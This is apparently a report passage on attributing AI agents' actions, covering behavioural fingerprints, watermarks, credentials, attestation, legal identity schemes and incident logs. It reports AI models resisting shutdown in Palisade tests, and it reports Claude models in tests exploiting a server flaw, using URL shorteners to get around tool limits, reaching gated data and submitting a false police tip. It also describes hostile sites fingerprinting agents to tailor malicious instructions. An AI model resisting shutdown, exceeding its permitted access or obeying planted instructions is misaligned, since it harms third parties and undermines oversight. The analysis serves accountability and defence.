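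These efforts haven't yet produced a common identifier. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* observes that companies' agent platforms increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in a different format. It also distinguishes a credential, which establishes who is acting and with what authority, from evidence that the agent is reliable.

Remote attestation gives a service evidence about which software is running. A protected part of the processor calculates a hash of the loaded program and signs the result with a key that the program's operator can't read. The service compares this hash with that of an approved version. In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), the agent's permission to act is tied to this hash, so another process on a compromised machine can't reuse the permission.

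A valid attestation shows that genuine hardware loaded a particular program. If that program is a harness that rents its model from another company, the program's hash doesn't cover the model's weights. An attested agent can still follow malicious instructions on a web page, because the page doesn't alter the program.

### Copies, stolen keys and hostile operators

The table compares the methods in the situations where identification is hardest.

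| Method | Who has to cooperate? | Can it tell copies apart? | What can a key thief do? | What can a hostile operator do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Nobody at the time of the act, but someone must supply reference sessions | No | There is no key to steal | Change the model or imitate another agent |
| Watermark | The party that controls the agent's choices, and a holder of the key | Only if they have different keys or hidden numbers | Forge the owner's mark | Leave the mark out |
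| Signed credential | The issuer, the operator and the service that checks it | Only if each has its own private key | Act under the agent's name until the credential expires or the issuer cancels it | Change the model and keep the key |
| Remote attestation | The hardware maker, the operator and the service that checks it | Only if the hardware gives each its own key | Sign false reports about the software | Change anything the hash doesn't cover |

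A shared key does not help tell two copies of an agent apart. To find out which of forty copies a web page hijacked, an operator would need to have given each copy its own key before the incident. Copying the agent must not also copy its key, which is one reason to keep keys in hardware.

Credentials and watermarks differ most in practice when an operator refuses to take part. A service can turn away any agent that doesn't present a credential, but it can require a watermark only if it has the secret key needed to check for one. A watermark is more useful once the operator no longer controls the log. Gao and colleagues note that a reseller can delete a signature from a log, whereas a behavioural mark is part of the actions themselves.

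If the file company had required credentials, and the intruder had used the same private key on both Mondays, the company could have linked the sessions much more easily. But the intruder already changed its account name, payment card and network address, so it would probably have changed its credential too. The issuer could make this harder by checking which person or company is behind each request, although an intruder could still use a stolen or borrowed identity. If the two credentials were unrelated, the company would again have only the behaviour to compare.

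### Has someone replaced the agent?

An operator could obtain a credential for an approved model, then switch to a cheaper model and keep signing with the same key. Every signature would still be valid. Behaviour can help detect the switch because it depends on the model that is running now.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, build this check into an identity scheme with four layers:

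| Layer | What it records | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A hash of the model's weights, its version and its settings | Which model the agent is supposed to run |
| Behaviour | Measurements such as response time and refusal rate | Whether the agent still acts as expected |
| Cryptography | A unique identifier and public key | Whether the agent controls the right private key |
| Delegation | The human owner, permissions and dates | Who authorised the agent, and for what |

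Agents that run the same release share a hash, so only the key distinguishes them. Because the scheme is meant to work without special hardware, the hash is a signed claim about which model should be running. The behavioural layer is therefore the main protection against a later switch of model.

In one example from Ramil and colleagues, an agent is documented as replying in under 200 milliseconds, but 95% of its replies over 30 days arrive within 220 milliseconds. The system flags the mismatch. The researchers accept that the cause could be tampering, a busy server or a gradual change in the model. Their other examples, the refusal rate and the average trade size, could also change without a new model, for instance because customers started asking for different things. Someone who swapped the model could deliberately match all three measures.

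Tests designed to recognise models would be a stronger check. When granting the credential, the issuer could record the agent's behaviour on fixed tasks, as Wang and colleagues did for LIDAR, and repeat them later in the same harness. This is easier than identifying an unknown intruder, because the credential already names the agent and an honest operator will help with the initial recording.

The check is weaker against someone who steals the key and runs the same model in the same harness, because the thief's agent would behave the same way on the fixed tasks. The thief's aims might still show in ordinary work, although Shavit's detector missed most of the calls made after a simulated takeover.

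False alarms also limit what the issuer should do with a result. Suppose it checks 1,000 agents a week, someone has replaced one of them, and the check catches 80% of replacements but wrongly flags 5% of unchanged agents. It would flag about 50 unchanged agents every week and would usually flag the replaced one. Cancelling every flagged credential would mostly punish honest operators, so the issuer would do better to ask the flagged agents for a fresh attestation or give them a longer set of tasks.

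## What does a behavioural match contribute to accountability?

A behavioural match can help an investigator find the person or company responsible, but it can't identify them. Courts and regulators act against people and companies, and a match usually identifies only a model. Account records, contracts and developers' logs connect that model to a person or company. In one of the best-documented incidents of 2026, the developer's log was enough to establish who was responsible, without a behavioural match.

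### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues argue that the question "which AI did it?" contains two problems. Thin identity ties an AI's action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks have to know which customer is behind a transfer. Thick identity identifies the AI agent itself, a group of AI processes that pursue the same goals consistently enough for a penalty to influence them.

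Thin identity requires identification at the level of the deployment, specifically of its operator. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI asks why the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The records include an agent that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody admits to running.

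A fingerprint might show whether the unidentified agent behind the intrusion was a Claude model. But Arbel and colleagues think it would be naive to conclude that Anthropic had ordered the intrusion, because malice or a mistake by a user is more likely. The fingerprint would match any user's agent running on that model equally well, so it could not show which user was responsible.

Thick identity doesn't correspond to any of the five levels. Suppose someone tells one copy of a model to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The copies have the same weights, but they may cooperate or compete, depending on how strongly each prioritises its own instruction. Conversely, several different models working towards one aim might count as a single agent.

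Arbel and colleagues use the example of twins, Anna and Betty, to show why this matters for punishment. Anna gets the blame whenever Betty does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both are content as long as either one succeeds, Anna will willingly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

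Exact copies of an AI could be like either pair of twins, and a fingerprint would match them in both cases.

Evidence about shared goals would have to come from how copies treat one another, and little exists so far. Arbel and colleagues cite Palisade Research's tests of whether AI models resist being shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. However, the message also made the shutdown sound permanent, which could have increased resistance even in a model with no interest in its copies.

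### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to solve both problems. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued, but AIs would run it. Its human owners would have to disclose who they are. Every official action would carry a digital certificate, and the law would treat anything done under that certificate as the company's act, whichever AI did it.

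In the home internet example, the AI in charge would hold a master key and give its helpers limited permissions. One helper could view the network settings but not change them, and another could spend up to $100. After an intrusion, an investigator could trace the permission back to the master key and then to the human owner, which would establish thin identity.

Thick identity is supposed to follow from self-interest. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the AI with the master key would risk both if it shared control with an AI that had other aims. It would therefore give broad permissions only to AIs it trusted to share its goals. A-corps whose controlling AI chose badly would lose their assets and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals. Such A-corps would respond to fines, so nobody outside would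 need to know how many AIs were involved.

The proposal works less well for intruders. An action legally counts as an A-corp's only if it is signed with the certificate, so an AI breaking into the file company could leave the certificate off. Banks and email services could refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate, but an intruder doesn't need the victim's consent. The victim would again have to compare logs. A behavioural match might help link an unsigned break-in to an A-corp's signed work, but it would also fit other A-corps that ran the same model in the same harness.

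Another objection is that someone who expected trouble could invest very little, because Arbel and colleagues would normally limit owners' losses to what they had invested. They reply that courts can already pursue owners personally if a company has too little capital or exists to hide fraud. They would also accept unlimited liability if experience showed that it was necessary.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime. Such businesses might also move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues think governments could prevent this by controlling access to their markets and to computing power. They also discuss the objections that A-corps treat software as a person, that an AI might behave well only until it could safely stop, and that people could gradually lose power to AIs.

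The claim about thick identity is still mainly a prediction. Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which language models adapt to changing legal penalties. This is some evidence that models respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that a group of AIs would protect a company's assets for years.

### Holding people responsible

Other legal scholars see no need to identify the AI agent itself. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans when AI causes benefits or injuries. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that existing technical and commercial arrangements already limit harmful behaviour by agents, and that responsibility should remain with people and the firms that deploy them.

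On this view, an investigator mainly needs to know who held the account, what the contract allowed and who could have prevented the harm. The model is like the make of car in a hit-and-run, which may help the police find the driver but usually doesn't affect whether the driver is liable.

If agents run by many unconnected operators cause the same kind of harm, the fault may lie in the model, and its developer may be the only one who can correct it. In that case, the investigator needs a match that identifies the model. But the investigator must allow for the model's popularity, because a model used by 40% of all agents will turn up in about 40% of incidents even if it is no more dangerous than the others.

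Arbel and colleagues agree that human liability is necessary but don't think it is enough. The responsible person may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Even a careful owner may be unable to predict what an agent will do, and then punishing the owner won't prevent the next incident. They compare this to a shop worker who commits a murder. The law may hold the employer liable, but it also punishes the worker, who could easily have chosen not to kill.

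This comparison works only if an AI responds to punishment roughly as a worker would. Fining an A-corp would reduce the value of something humans own, so the owners would have a reason to choose and supervise their AIs more carefully even if the AIs were indifferent to the fines. Thick identity adds to deterrence only if the AIs also change their behaviour.

The file company's more urgent problem is finding a responsible person. If a fingerprint suggested that the intruder used a particular rented model, the company would know which provider to ask for account records. There might be no such provider for a model that anyone can download.

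### What the law requires

Current rules put duties on companies, and some require them to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help people notice risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. Data protection law can change these periods.

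These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, and to August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products.

The Act's most specific logging rule concerns systems that recognise people from a distance. Their logs must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. An investigator who matches agents by their behaviour would do well to keep the same records, but the Act doesn't require it.

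US state laws focus on reporting incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to report such incidents within 72 hours. In California, critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

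None of these rules requires anyone to identify an agent by its behaviour. Arbel and colleagues point out that SB 53 also gives no method for attributing an escape from human control when a system runs as millions of instances. Requiring fingerprints wouldn't solve this problem, because identical instances have identical fingerprints.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described what some Claude models did on outside websites during tests and internal work. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data that should have required an access token or a fee. They also used URL shorteners to get around limits on a tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world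 impact minimal. But *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company didn't disclose how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate how common such behaviour is.

Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to think of example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and had a form for submitting tips. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model submitted a tip at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. It began "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing someone near the street named on the page. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive,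 but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

The website marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28 and told the police on October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records and called the delay "unacceptable".

The police website's record could establish what the tip contained and when it arrived. It might also have included a network address that pointed to Anthropic or a cloud company. But the record alone couldn't show that the sighting was invented or that a model had written about it. The police had the tip on record for 81 days before they learned either fact.

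Anthropic's log could establish nearly everything else. It identified the model version, the task, the instructions and Anthropic as the operator, which is all that thin identity requires. The log is also relevant to fault, because it shows that the instructions left a gap.

However, somebody had to find the right transcript. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how difficult this can be. The company had found three intrusions by searching about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, but the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August and discovered a fourth intrusion in it, from January.

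The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious. According to Rijo, Anthropic looked for cases that serious first, and only then started looking for less serious ones, such as the false tip.

At least six months passed between the January intrusion and its discovery. A company that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum set by the EU might have had none left to search, although the EU rule might not cover logs from internal tests.

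A behavioural fingerprint could have established much less than Anthropic's log did. If the police website had recorded clicks and keystrokes, a classifier might have recognised the visitor as an agent and perhaps suggested that it was Haiku 4.5. Even that would have been difficult, because filling in one form involves few separate decisions.

Haiku 4.5 has many users, so a customer using it to play a prank could have left the same fingerprint as Anthropic's test. In that case, the customer would have been the operator responsible. The exact wording and time of the tip are much better evidence that the police record and Anthropic's transcript describe the same event.

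A fingerprint might have been more useful for connecting this tip with other submissions. The model was working on randomly selected pages, so other websites may have received forms from the same test. If their owners had compared records, they might have suspected a common source from the similar behaviour before Anthropic's review. But each owner would first have had to notice a form that looked like ordinary spam.

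The American reporting laws would probably have made little difference. The tip injured nobody and posed no risk of a catastrophe, so it almost certainly wasn't a critical safety incident. Even if it had been, both deadlines would have begun only when the developer learned of it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and told the police nine days later. The laws also require a report to the state, so the affected website might still not hear about the incident.

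### Which uses suit a behavioural match?

The table shows what a behavioural match can contribute to four possible uses, and what evidence should confirm it.

| Use | Level | What a match can contribute | Evidence to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for a substituted model | Model version or configured model | Good evidence if the customer can choose the test tasks | The provider's records of which model handled the requests |
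| Grouping incidents | Deployment | A reason to compare two incidents more closely | Shared accounts, payments, servers or stolen data |
| Spotting a hijacked agent | Copy | A warning that one copy has started to act differently | The text the copy read before the change |
| Naming an operator | Deployment | A suggestion of which provider to ask | Account records and contracts |

Behavioural matching is best suited to checking whether a provider has substituted a different model. The provider has already claimed to be running a particular model, and the customer can repeat the test if the result is unclear.

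An operator looking for a hijacked agent has the advantage of knowing how that agent normally behaves, but Shavit's detector did poorly at spotting hijacked tasks. Pausing an agent after every warning would mostly interrupt normal work.

Grouping incidents is harder because an investigator has to distinguish deployments that may run the same model. Most of the highest-scoring pairs in Park and colleagues' search were false links, so a list of such pairs would be a poor basis for an accusation.

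Even a weak match may justify asking for records before they are deleted. If the file company suspected a particular provider's model, it could ask the provider to preserve its logs from the two Monday nights. A mistaken request would cause some inconvenience, but if the company waited, the only record of the customer's account might be deleted. The company would not have to name a culprit, and the provider could search its logs by time and by the content of the requests sent to the model.

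### The costs of watching agents

Agents handle their users' private affairs, so a complete log of an agent's actions may contain invoices, messages, medical questions and passwords. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts covered material such as tests and training. A similar search of customers' sessions would expose far more private information, even if software did most of the reading.

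An operator could reduce this privacy risk by storing only the features needed for a fingerprint, such as counts of actions and the lengths of pauses, and deleting the rest. But an expert challenging a match could not then check how the software had converted the original events into those features. One compromise is to keep the raw log for a fixed period, restrict who can read it, and extend the period only for sessions involved in an incident.

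A website would have to record every visitor's clicks and keystrokes to find the agents among them. Keystroke timings can also identify human typists, so a website that collected this data only to detect agents could still be able to track people across accounts.

Fingerprints can help attackers too. Some malicious instructions work better on one model than on another, so a hostile website could observe an agent's first clicks, guess its model and then show it the instructions most likely to work. This could be useful even if the guesses were too inaccurate to support an accusation, because a wrong guess would only mean a failed attempt.

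Operators can make their agents harder to recognise by adding random delays or changing how the agents browse. This protects honest agents from hostile websites, but also makes it harder for a victim to link a harmful agent's sessions. Attackers could also use published reference fingerprints as easily as investigators could. Restricting the fingerprints to a few trusted laboratories would reduce this risk, but victims and defendants would then depend on those laboratories to test a match.
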